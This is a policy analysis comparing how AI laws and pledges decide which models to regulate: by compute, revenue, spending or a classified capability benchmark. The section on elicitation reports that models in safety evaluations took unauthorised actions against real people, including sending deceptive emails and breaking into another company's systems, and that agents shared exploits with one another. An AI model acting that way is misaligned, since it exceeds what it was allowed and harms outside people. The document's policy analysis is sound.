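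The case for a spending trigger therefore depends mostly on whether spending is a better proxy than compute. Spending is harder to get around by technical means, since a company that trains smaller models more cleverly still pays its researchers. But it is hard to define which spending counts. The proposal's sample text covers research with the "express or foreseeable aim" of reasoning comparable to a typical human's, and a company could argue for years about which of its projects have that aim. As with compute, this matters only near the threshold, so the case for a spending trigger is stronger if few companies spend close to $1 billion.

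### The objection that danger does not depend on income

A model that can help someone make a biological weapon is equally dangerous whether its developer earns $5 million or $5 billion. On this view, a revenue test exempts companies for a reason unrelated to the harm the law is meant to prevent. The California Report makes the same point in its warning about DeepSeek.

One reply is that the test is about who can afford the duties. A company with 30 employees might have to stop its research to write a framework, carry out regular assessments and undergo an annual audit. This is a fair reason for lighter duties, but it does not justify California's decision to place no testing duty on small frontier developers. A company that could pay for 10^26 operations could probably also pay for a few standard tests.

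Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the most advanced systems pose distinctive risks, such as sophisticated deception during training, and that these will appear first at the companies that spend the most. They argue that governments would learn what to look for by regulating those companies. They admit they have no very good answer if dangerous abilities spread to cheaper models. Society might then need rules on possessing powerful models, which they fear would threaten personal liberty, or heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure.

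The dispute is therefore about how quickly dangerous abilities become cheap to develop. If smaller companies need five years to match the leaders, a revenue or spending test covers nearly every developer that matters, and regulators have time to extend it. If they need only one year, the law covers the first dangerous model but misses similar models that smaller companies release soon after.

Under the July 2025 version of SB 53, if the Attorney General had found that developers with fewer resources might create substantial catastrophic risk, the office would have had to send the legislature a proposal promptly, but it could not have extended the law to those developers itself. The enacted statute provides only for annual recommendations from the Department of Technology on the definitions, and it requires the department to aim the large-developer category at "well-resourced" developers.

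### Four hard cases

The thresholds below are real, but the other figures are invented. The last column applies Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample cutoff of $1 billion a year.

| Developer | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act | Sample spending line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-funded laboratory: 2 × 10^26 operations, $20 million revenue in three years, $1.5 billion AI spending a year | Light duties | Lowest tier | Covered |
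| Laboratory with a large parent: 2 × 10^26 operations, $10 million own revenue, $400 million AI spending a year, parent's revenue $40 billion a year | Large | Large, or lowest tier on a literal reading | Not covered |
| Foreign developer that publishes its weights: 1.5 × 10^26 operations, $200 million revenue and $300 million AI spending a year | Light duties | Lowest tier | Not covered |
| Rich company with a smaller model: 8 × 10^25 operations, $100 billion revenue and $8 billion AI spending a year | No duties | No duties | Covered |

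Investors often fund AI research years before customers do, so a revenue test can miss a well-funded developer. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) puts OpenAI's annual research spending at roughly 150% of its revenue, and xAI's valuation of $80 billion at about 800 times its last annual revenue. That implies revenue of about $100 million for xAI, which at around the same time released Grok 3, the first public model that Epoch AI puts clearly above 10^26 operations. xAI's own revenue was therefore well below California's $500 million threshold. Including its affiliates' revenue would probably have put it above the threshold, because Elon Musk also controlled the social network X and the rocket company SpaceX.

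An independent laboratory has no such affiliates. The one in the table has spent $4.5 billion in three years, more than four times the FRONTIER Act's minimum for a large developer, but it avoids the audit because its revenue is too low. New York's original test would have put it in the category with the heaviest duties. This is the clearest flaw in the revenue tests, and legislators could correct it by changing "and" to "or".

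If a laboratory's parent has $40 billion in revenue, SB 53 counts that revenue, whatever the parent sells, so the laboratory is a large frontier developer even if its own income is trivial. This makes sense, since the parent can pay for compliance. The $40 billion would not count if the same company were only a minority investor without control, even if it had provided most of the laboratory's money. SB 53 does not define control, so disputes over investors with a large stake and some special rights could end in court.

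The FRONTIER Act is meant to work the same way, but it defines an affiliate as an entity that controls, is controlled by, or is under common control with another "through an intermediary". The House bill lacks the words "directly or indirectly", which SB 53 includes. Under a literal reading, a parent that owns the laboratory through a holding company is an affiliate, but one that owns it directly is not. In the second case, the laboratory's own $10 million of revenue would leave it in the lowest tier. A court might well reject that reading because it defeats the purpose of the clause, but Congress could easily fix the wording first.

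A company might also split its research among subsidiaries to keep each one below a spending line. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect this to fail, because banking and labour law already have tests that treat companies under common control as one, and because so few companies work at the frontier that the split would be obvious. Their sample text has no affiliate clause, however, and would need one.

SB 53 may apply to a foreign developer that publishes its model's weights. The law has no exemption for open models, and its definition of deploying a model includes making it available for others to copy or modify, so publishing the weights counts as a release. The statute is not expressly limited to companies based in California, and Morrison Foerster thinks it may apply outside the state. New York's law covers a model only if someone develops, deploys or operates it at least partly in New York.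 A model that anyone there can download might meet that test.

The developer owes California a transparency report and incident reports, but it faces no civil penalty under SB 53 because its revenue is below $500 million. A foreign conglomerate with $50 billion in revenue would owe the full set of duties and could be fined, but the Attorney General would have trouble collecting the fine if the company had no assets in the United States. If the company were private, outsiders could not easily check its revenue.

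Revenue is an especially poor measure here because a company that gives a model away earns little from it, however many people use it. A spending test is better in principle, but this developer spends too little to meet the sample threshold and would still fall short if it tripled its budget.

SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act do not cover a company with $100 billion in revenue whose model is below their compute threshold, even if that model matches the leading ones. Ball and Ramakrishnan's test covers the company because of its spending, and would also cover one that spends $1.2 billion a year on models that nobody considers dangerous.

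If the company trained one larger model, it would become a large frontier developer under SB 53. Its framework would have to cover only its frontier models, so it could keep releasing the smaller one without publishing any risk assessment. The law's whistleblower protection is broader and covers catastrophic risks from any foundation model. Once the company is a frontier developer, safety staff who warn the state about the smaller model are therefore legally protected, even though the statute does not require the company to assess that model.

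## Designation by capability

SB 53 does not cover the rich company's smaller model because the law's threshold is based on the number of operations used to train a model, regardless of what the model can do. Other rules and pledges refer to capability in two ways that people often confuse. One is designation, in which an authority assesses a particular model and decides that the rule covers it. The other is a relative definition, which sets the scope by comparison with the most advanced models and may not specify who makes the comparison.

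The European Union combines designation with a relative definition, because the Commission can designate a model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the leading models. The US executive order of June 2026 relies on designation. The pledge that AI companies signed in Seoul in 2024 uses only a relative definition.

### Annex XIII and the EU's power to designate

The EU presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 operations belong in the systemic-risk class, so designation matters mainly for models below that threshold. Under Article 52 of the AI Act, the Commission may designate a model on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises the AI Office. Annex XIII lists the criteria.

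| Annex XIII criterion | What the Commission considers | When the evidence first exists |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Their number | Before training |
| Training data | Quality or size, for example in tokens | Before training |
| Training compute | FLOP, or estimates of cost, time or energy | Before training, as an estimate |
| Inputs and outputs | Types such as text, images or biological sequences, and the state of the art for each | Before training |
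| Benchmarks and evaluations | Tasks the model can do without more training, ability to learn new ones, autonomy, scalability, access to tools | After training |
| Reach in the EU market | Presumed high with at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU | After release |
| End-users | Number registered | After release |

Only one row concerns test results. The annex does not weight the criteria, and the Act's preamble calls for an overall assessment, so the Commission could designate a model because of its size, data and users without having tested it.

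Suppose a start-up uses 2 × 10^24 operations to distil a leading model into a smaller one that scores almost as well on public benchmarks. The smaller model's number of parameters and compute count against designation, while its benchmark results count in favour. The Commission can still designate the model, but it would have to explain why the benchmark results outweigh the other criteria. The start-up could reply that distillation often raises scores on a few tests more than it raises general ability.

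Under the annex, a mediocre chatbot with 12,000 business customers in the EU is presumed to have a high impact on the market because of its reach, and Article 51 allows designation for an equivalent impact as well as for equivalent capabilities. But Article 3 defines systemic risk as a risk specific to high-impact capabilities, which a mediocre chatbot lacks, so its provider would have a good argument against designation. The user criterion also fits open-weight models badly. Companies can download the weights without registering, so a very popular open model might have few registered users.

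The scientific panel can send an alert, with reasons and relevant facts, if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk class. Article 52 refers only to alerts about a concrete risk. This looks like a drafting error, but it makes little difference because the Commission can act without an alert. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information it needs from a provider. The EU can therefore investigate a model whose developer has not notified anyone, but only after someone becomes suspicious. As of early December 2026, no designation appears to be public.

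### The classified cyber benchmark in Executive Order 14409

The American order followed Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 of Mythos, a model that could find thousands of unknown vulnerabilities in widely used software. Anthropic delayed the model's release and gave a preview to 150 organisations involved in cyber defence, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*. This is why the order's trigger concerns only hacking.

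Section 3 of the order, in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets out the procedure:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, the civilian cyber defence agency, develop a classified benchmarking process to assess the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models.
2. Under that process, the government sets the threshold at which a model should become a "covered frontier model".
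3. The director of the NSA makes the determination, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and others.
4. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government work together to choose the partners who get early access, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure.

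The order isn't entirely clear about what the NSA director determines. Grammatically, "such a determination" seems to refer to the threshold, because the previous sentence tells officials to "determine the threshold". The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) interprets the order as giving the director authority over both the standard and the decision about each model. Officials will probably apply it that way, since the order assigns nobody else the decisions on individual models.

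The 30 days end when trusted partners get the model, which can be well before the public does. If a company planned to give hospitals and banks access on September 1 and everyone else on October 1, the government could have the model from August 2, two months before the public release. Breaking Defense describes the period as 30 days before publication, which would be accurate only if partners and the public got the model on the same day. Trump rejected an earlier draft that allowed 90 days, and David Sacks welcomed the shorter period because laboratories could comply without delaying their releases.

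Section 3 ends by stating that it must not be read as authorising mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have created such a system anyway without statutory authority.

A developer can refuse to hand over its model but cannot refuse the designation, as Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, points out in a post that Breaking Defense quotes. The order attaches no duty to the label, so the immediate effect is small. But customers and other agencies might treat a designated model as dangerous. The order also creates no right that a developer could enforce in court, so a company that thought the NSA had made a mistake would have to challenge the designation under some other law.

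Some critics also think the voluntary part isn't voluntary in practice. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* points out that on June 12, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. On June 26, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of trusted partners, at the government's request, and it launched the model broadly after the administration's approval in July. These events suggest that a large laboratory could not comfortably refuse a request. They don't show that the classified benchmark played any part, since export controls rest on a separate legal power.

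### The unpublished framework

The White House completed its framework for voluntary access by the August 1 deadline, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). It declined to publish the text. On August 4, officials went through it with staff from selected companies, and most of what outsiders know comes from people briefed on those discussions.

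Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework defines a covered frontier model as one that is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state of the art" or "national security risk". The order mentions only a score on a cyber benchmark. If the reports are accurate, the framework therefore adds conditions that officials can interpret as they like. Companies also heard that they should submit versions close to release, and that their own employees would have limited access to a model during the review.

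The restriction on employees is surprising for a voluntary scheme, but it addresses a gap. Companies often use a model internally long before they release it, and most rules barely cover that period. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, noted that an unreleased OpenAI model was partly behind the Hugging Face break-in. A review that starts shortly before launch would still miss most internal use, even if it limited access for the last 30 days.

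### The exemption for open-weight models

The framework reportedly exempts open-weight models. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) attributes this to three people familiar with the policy, and Axios reported the same from unnamed sources. The sources may well overlap, since both outlets were reporting on the same meeting. According to Axios, the text also states that nothing in it restricts open models after release.

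The best argument against the exemption is that a developer can't recall weights once people have copied them, so a review before release matters more for an open model than for a closed one. Nolan observes that the exemption also covers the models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI that most worry Washington.

However, including those Chinese models might not have achieved much, because Chinese companies would be unlikely to hand unreleased models to the NSA under a voluntary American scheme. Once a company has published the weights, the agency can download the model and run its benchmark without permission. Under the exemption, the agency mainly loses early access to open models from American developers, who might have cooperated. Some of those developers are also unhappy, because they fear that customers will prefer closed models that the government appears to have approved.

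The order doesn't exclude open models from designation, so the NSA could decide that an open model is above its threshold, even though the framework would offer the model's developer no review.

### The status of the framework since August

Officials are still withholding the text. Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, sued on September 1 to enforce its freedom of information request (Protect Democracy, *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). About a week later, more than 25 organisations from left and right asked the White House to publish the framework (Stan, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, 2026). The first documents the government released in the lawsuit ran to 132 pages, nearly all redacted (Marcus, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, 2026).

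On October 30 the government told Protect Democracy that it was withholding all 30 records it had found in response to a narrower request. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the index of those records, which lists a seven-page document dated July 31 and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The government withheld that document partly under Exemption 1 of the Freedom of Information Act, which protects classified information. This is hard to reconcile with what a White House official told Axios in August. Defending the decision not to publish, he said that officials need not broadcast everything that is unclassified.

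Another 28 records are messages sent to AI laboratories between June 25 and September 17 that identify trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model. The government was apparently treating at least one model as covered five weeks before it finished the framework. The earliest message was sent the day before OpenAI's limited launch of GPT-5.6, but the index doesn't name the model, so the timing may be a coincidence. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's reasons in the documents it reviewed.

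### Relative definitions in the Seoul and Paris pledges

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and others joined later. The commitments apply to "frontier AI", meaning very capable general-purpose models or systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". The definition covers systems as well as models, which matters because a weaker model with good tools may do more than a stronger model alone. Signatories promise to assess the risks of their frontier models before deploying them and to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate".

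The UK government had used almost the same definition before its Bletchley Park summit in 2023, but that version referred to "today's most advanced models". Taken literally, "today's" fixes the standard at the level of 2023, so the definition covers more models every year. The Seoul wording has no date, so its standard rises with the leading models and the number of models it covers may stay small.

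The Seoul text doesn't specify who decides whether a model matches the most advanced ones, so each signatory decides for itself. It has to choose which models to compare its own with, which tests to use and how far its model can trail the others and still count as a match. It also has to decide whether to include rivals' unreleased models, which it can't test, and whether a model that is best at programming but fifth at everything else matches the leaders.

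People apply the definition loosely. The Center for American Progress, for example, uses the version with "today's" and credits OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind with a clear lead, but it also lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI as developers of frontier models. The definition could cover only the first three companies or all eight, depending on how strictly one reads it. Samsung and IBM both signed the Seoul commitments, but on a strict reading they may have had no models to assess.

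Relative definitions can also exempt a model that is more dangerous than one they covered earlier, and better measurement wouldn't solve this. Suppose a company's model equals the best in January. In March a rival releases a much stronger one, and in April the company releases an improved model that is still well behind the rival's. The pledge covers the January model but not the April one, though the April model can do more harm. Defenders may have adapted in the meantime, for instance by using the rival's model to find and fix vulnerabilities. That is a reasonable argument for exempting the April model where the risk is cyberattacks, but a weaker one for biological weapons, because protection against them takes years to build. A margin, such as the one-year lag that Brundage and colleagues allow in their definition of frontier AI, makes the problem smaller and easier to manage.

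The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on November 9, 2026, gives its signatories even more discretion than the Seoul commitments do. It commits them to outside testing "where appropriate" and sets no common risk limits, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026). Because the signatories have not agreed how dangerous a model must be before testing is appropriate, a company can keep the promise without having any particular model tested, however the Call defines advanced AI. The Seoul commitments require a risk assessment of every model within their scope, though the company may carry it out alone.

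### The case for a capability trigger

A capability trigger makes a model's measured abilities the condition for coverage. The argument for it has four premises:

1. A rule on testing before release exists to find models with dangerous abilities.
2. Compute, revenue and spending sometimes give the wrong answer about which models have those abilities.
3. Evaluators can measure the abilities well enough to give a better answer.
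4. An authority can do this in time and treat all developers alike.

If all four are true, a trigger based on measured ability will cover the right models with fewer errors than one based on a proxy. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, makes a similar case for the June order. It argues that a government benchmark that can detect when a model crosses a dangerous threshold is a sounder basis than Biden's order had.

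Few people reject the first two premises outright, though how often compute is misleading is an empirical question. Most disagreement is about whether evaluators can measure dangerous abilities reliably and whether a government can be trusted to act on the results.

### Testing a model to learn whether it must be tested

Designation by capability is circular because nobody knows which models are dangerous before testing them. In the American scheme, the NSA can benchmark an unreleased closed model only if the developer hands it over, and the developer is supposed to hand it over if it is above the benchmark's threshold. A top official at the agency has said that it wants access to "all" AI models, according to DiMolfetta's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). Access to all models would avoid this circularity, since the agency has to see models below the threshold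 to find the ones above it. But the threshold would then no longer decide which models the government tests.

A voluntary scheme makes things worse, because the developers with the most to lose from a designation have the least reason to ask.

A regulator could avoid this circularity by using two different tests. A short screening test, perhaps a day of automated tasks, would determine which models need a specialist evaluation lasting several weeks, much as doctors use a cheap blood test to decide who needs a scan. Some models would still have to take the screening test before anyone had shown them to be dangerous, so the rule needs another condition to select them. Capability therefore can't be the only criterion, but it can determine which models go on to the full evaluation.

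### How hard the evaluators try

Evaluators call the work of getting a model to show everything it can do elicitation. They might give the model better instructions, more attempts, more computing time or better tools. The score depends on all of these, so a capability threshold means little unless the rule also specifies the elicitation effort.

Suppose a benchmark has 50 hacking tasks, and a model becomes covered if it solves at least half of them. On each task the model succeeds in 20% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent. With n attempts per task, the expected share of tasks that it solves at least once is:

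1 − 0.8^n

A model with a 20% chance of success on each attempt has about a 49% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts, which is just under the threshold. The chance rises to 59% with four attempts and 67% with five. Whether the rule covers this model therefore depends on whether the evaluators stop after three attempts or four. Counting a single success in several attempts is reasonable for hacking, because an attacker can usually tell when an attack has worked and can keep trying until it does.

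Two recent episodes show how much test conditions can matter. Nolan reports that during evaluations in July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute gave models internet access and switched off key cyber-safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. A test with the filters on would probably have measured a lower ability, but someone who stole the weights could run the model without the filters. In the other episode, OpenAI's agents struggled with security tasks under normal constraints and began leaving one another notes to share partial exploits and divide up the work. A benchmark that gave each task to a single agent would not have measured any ability they gained by cooperating.

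Regulators can write the test conditions into the rule, including the number of attempts, the tools, the computing budget and whether the safeguards are on. They can also set the threshold below the level that worries them. If a model scoring 50% would be dangerous, a threshold of 25% leaves room for abilities that the evaluators failed to bring out, but it also covers more harmless models. For cyber abilities, the NSA presumably has staff who know how a skilled attacker would use a model, which gives it an advantage over a developer who would prefer a low score.

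Stronger elicitation also makes the test more dangerous. During the institute's evaluations, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations, such as sending deceptive emails. In a separate test that a contractor had misconfigured, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 broke into another company's systems. A rule that requires demanding tests of many models therefore also requires funding for secure places to run them.

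### Abilities outside the benchmark

The June order's benchmark covers only cyber capabilities. A general-purpose model that gave excellent help with a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would fall below the threshold. The "national security risks" in the reported framework might include biology, but without a definition nobody outside the government can tell. Annex XIII is broader, since it covers benchmarks in general and mentions biological sequences as a type of input or output.

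A single benchmark could plausibly be enough for the leading general-purpose models. They learn from similar broad data and tend to improve at many things together, so the best at hacking will usually be the best at chemistry too. The case for a single benchmark is much weaker for a model trained heavily in one field, which a compute threshold is also likely to miss.

Adding benchmarks for other dangers would help, but it would also flag more harmless models. If each of four tests wrongly flags 5% of harmless models, and the errors are independent, together they wrongly flag about 19% (1 − 0.95^4). That may be acceptable if flagged models only get a closer look, but it would be a poor basis for delaying a release.

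### A threshold that outsiders cannot check

A secret threshold makes it harder to assume that an authority will treat developers alike. A company that doesn't know the threshold can't plan for it, and a court or a journalist can't compare two similar models and ask why the government designated only one. The Center for American Progress worries that an administration could hold up one company's model while letting a competitor's through. In *The Many Open Questions* (October 2026), Adam Conner, the center's vice president for technology policy, wrote that it was still unclear which models the framework covered.

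Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) grants that some of the secrecy in the process may be unavoidable. If developers knew the test tasks, they could train a model to fail them, or to do well on them without becoming better at anything else. The tasks might also reveal which weaknesses in computer systems the NSA knows about.

But these reasons apply only to the tasks. Teachers keep exam questions secret but publish the syllabus, the marking rules and the appeals process. The government could similarly publish the abilities it measures, the test conditions, the process for disputing a result and, after release, the names of the models it designated. It is harder to justify withholding the seven-page framework, which large companies have already discussed with officials.

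The Federation of American Scientists proposes outside checks that wouldn't require publishing the benchmark. It wants the Defense Department to appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on money from AI developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision. The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners. The assessors could catch technical errors, but because they work for the government, they would do less to reassure someone who suspects political favouritism.

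The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* would have Congress direct a civilian body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to define frontier AI by the abilities that matter for the risks in question, consult industry and update the definition regularly. This would make the standard easier to see and dispute, but it would also give companies more opportunity to lobby for a definition that excludes their own models.

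### Compute as a first filter

Several of these problems are easier to solve if a rule uses compute to decide which developers must take a first test, and the results to decide what happens next. The California Report and LawAI both recommend using compute as an initial filter. The EU's presumption works partly this way, but a provider above 10^25 operations must meet the full duties while it argues that its model is too weak. If compute were only a filter, the provider would have no duty beyond the first test until the result came in.

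Suppose 100 models are above the compute threshold and ten of them are dangerous. A screening test catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags a fifth of the other 90, which is 18 models. Specialists then have to evaluate 27 models instead of 100. But one dangerous model passes the screening, and any dangerous models below the threshold are never screened. The authority could still designate these models if it could act on reports from researchers or customers, similar to the alerts that the EU's scientific panel can send.

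The compute threshold could also be lower than it is now, because the duty attached to it would be lighter. If H100 chips rent for $2 an hour, a $50,000 screening test would add about 0.3% to the cost of a training run of 10^25 operations, and about 3% to the cost of a run of 10^24 operations, which is about $1.6 million. A small developer would notice the expense but could probably afford it.

The weak point is that a developer screening its own model can stop after three attempts instead of four, which the compute filter doesn't prevent. The regulator would have to run the test itself, or repeat it on a random sample of models and penalize developers whose results it couldn't reproduce. For a closed model, either option requires a legal right of access, which Executive Order 14409 doesn't provide.

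## Does training compute track capability, and for how long?

Compute works as a first filter only if most of the models that need testing are above the line. In 2024 there were good reasons to expect that. Heim and Koessler (2024) set them out in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article that LawAI also published, makes nearly the same case. The argument has four premises:

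1. General-purpose models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and more capable models can do more harm.
2. Developers know how much compute a model will take before they finish training it.
3. Large training runs are hard to hide.
4. Only a few well-funded companies can afford them.

If all four are true, a compute threshold identifies the models most likely to be dangerous, early enough to test them before release, and doesn't burden small developers. Heim and Koessler don't claim more than that. They call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk and would use it to decide which models get a closer look, not which safety measures a developer must take. When they wrote in the summer of 2024, no developer had reported a model above 10^26 operations.

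### Compute and capability

The link between compute and capability rests on scaling laws. Researchers train models of several sizes and measure each one's loss, which is how badly it predicts text it has not seen. The loss L falls smoothly as compute C grows, roughly as:

L ≈ a × C^(−b)

Researchers fit the constants a and b to the data. If b were 0.05, ten times the compute would lower the loss by about 11%.

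Legislators, though, care about harm. A lower loss usually means more ability, and more ability usually means more potential for harm, but neither relationship is smooth. Early versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on arithmetic until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 operations, and then the scores jumped. Some researchers think such jumps occur because tests give no credit for nearly right answers. Even if they are right, the jumps matter to regulators, because a cyberattack also does no damage unless it works.

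Among models of the same period, compute tracks capability closely enough that Epoch AI estimates a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. When it tested this on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It got that accuracy by comparing only models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family and by leaving out reasoning models, which do a lot of extra computation before they answer. Even then, an estimate can fall on the wrong side of a legal threshold. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 operations to train, below the EU's threshold, but scored like a model trained with 1.5 × 10^25, above it.

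Training compute has recently been a poorer guide to capability among the most advanced models. xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, was trained with about 5 × 10^26 operations in the largest training run that Epoch AI knows of. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, xAI pre-trained it on more data than any earlier model, yet testers did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Meanwhile, the best score on Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, rose from 153 in November 2025 (Gemini 3 Pro) to 162 in June 2026 (Claude Fable 5). GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023.

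Developers publish little about training compute, so some of these newer models may well have used more than Grok 4. But *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an opinion piece in Epoch AI's newsletter, also concludes that capabilities improved over the past year without much growth in training compute.

### The same ability for less compute

Better algorithms and data let developers reach a given capability with less training compute each year. If the compute needed falls by a factor of g each year, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today will take 10^26 / g^t after t years. The requirement falls tenfold in 1 / log10(g) years, which is about two years if g is 3 and one year if g is 10.

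The most common estimate of g is about 3. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates: a halving of the required compute every eight months, from Epoch AI; a guess of about 4× a year, from Dario Amodei; and about 3× a year, from *The Price of Progress* (2025). *The Price of Progress* starts from the falling prices of open-weight models and divides out the falling price of hardware. Its figure is weaker support for the other two than it seems, because it measures the compute needed to answer questions, not to train a model.

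Coverage depends most on how quickly other developers can match an ability that somebody has already demonstrated. Their task is easier than the pioneer's because they know it can be done and can often learn from the leader's methods or outputs. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute that warns about extinction risks from AI, measured this for models released between 2023 and 2025. For each level on a benchmark index, the author identified the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model and fitted a line through them. The compute needed fell at a median rate of 16× a year, while a weighted average gave about 60×.

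| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute | What it measures | Time to fall tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024), as MIRI cites them | About 3× | Pre-training, 2012 to 2023 | 25 months |
| *The Price of Progress* | About 3× | Answering questions | 25 months |
| Epoch AI's newsletter | About 10×, probably between 2× and 50× | All training, including reinforcement learning | 12 months, probably between 7 and 40 |
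| MIRI | 16× to 60× | Matching an existing ability, 2023 to 2025 | 7 to 10 months |

The higher figures rest on little data. In the discussion under the full version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress*, a critic noted that the yearly rates in the detailed results ranged from about 1.2× to more than 19,000×, and suspected that two models that used unusually large amounts of compute, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, were driving the result. The author removed both and still got 16× and 44×, and the critic withdrew that objection. Other objections remain. Newer developers may train their models to do well on the benchmarks, and the method ignores the extra compute that reasoning models use to answer. Still, the critic forecast that the compute needed to match one leading open model would fall about thirteenfold in a year. The critic and the author disagree mostly about how much of that fall is real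 progress.

Epoch AI's newsletter reviews published estimates of yearly improvement, which range from 1.1× to 300×, and describes evidence that partly supports compute thresholds. Some improvements seem to help large training runs more than small ones. In one set of experiments, the gain from replacing an older design with the transformer was 6.3× at 10^15 operations and 26× at 3 × 10^16. If that pattern held for modern models, companies with the largest budgets would benefit most from each new idea, and compute would continue to distinguish them from the rest. But this is a long extrapolation, because the experiments stopped at 10^18 operations, ten million times below the EU's threshold.

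When developers catch up quickly, a more capable model can fall below a compute threshold that a weaker one exceeds. DeepSeek's V3.2-Exp, an open-weight model from September 2025, took an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 operations to train and scored about 66 on the index that the MIRI post uses. Grok 3, from seven months earlier, took 4.6 × 10^26 and scored between 45 and 50. DeepSeek's model scored higher with less than a hundredth of the compute, yet it is below both the American and European thresholds, while Grok 3 exceeds both. This comparison makes compute thresholds look especially poor because xAI had probably made up for weak algorithms with scale. The gap would be smaller against a more efficient leader.

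Open-weight models in general are not far behind closed ones. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found in June that the best open models had trailed the best closed models by four months since January, and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months in October. These lags don't show how much compute the open models took, but they suggest that a threshold covering only the leading models gives a regulator only months of warning.

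### What developers know in advance

Heim and Koessler argue that companies know how much compute a training run will use before they start, because a large run ties up tens of thousands of chips and so they plan it carefully. This is still true of pre-training but less true of everything that comes afterwards.

In 2024 they recommended counting only pre-training compute. Fine-tuning usually added about 1% to it, and the most they knew of for any large model was about 14%. They also noted that researchers had derived the scaling laws from pre-training compute, so there was no evidence that a cumulative total would predict ability better. Legislators in the EU, California and New York chose cumulative totals anyway. That now looks like the better choice, because reinforcement learning has grown to perhaps a fifth of the total for a model such as DeepSeek-R1, and a count that ignored it would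 miss much of the training that makes these models capable.

The drawback of counting compute used after pre-training is that nobody outside the companies has measured well how it relates to capability. Epoch AI's newsletter says there is too little public data even to estimate how fast this compute is growing. A developer can also keep adding reinforcement learning for as long as the results improve, so it may not know its final total until late in training. Suppose two companies both end at 1.2 × 10^26, one after pre-training with 1.1 × 10^26 and the other with 6 × 10^25. Both are frontier developers in California, but the first knew that before it began, and the second may have found out only a few weeks before release.

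### Computation at the time of answering

None of the thresholds include inference, the computation a finished model does when it answers. In an illustration from *Beyond Training*, an ability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in a model that reasons at length or tries many times.

Working on a single problem takes a model far less compute than training did. A model with 400 billion parameters that writes 10 million tokens while working on one hard problem performs about 8 × 10^18 operations, less than a millionth of the EU's training compute threshold. A user who wants a better answer can pay for a hundred times as much compute without changing the model's legal status. A model may therefore do things for its most determined users that it never did in the developer's tests, and laws that rely on training compute don't account for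 this.

Legislators could allow for improvements made after training by setting the compute threshold lower. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that methods applied after training can improve a model by as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute would. On those figures, a regulator worried about abilities that normally appear at 10^26 would need a threshold between 3 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^25.

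### Who can see a training run, and who can pay for one

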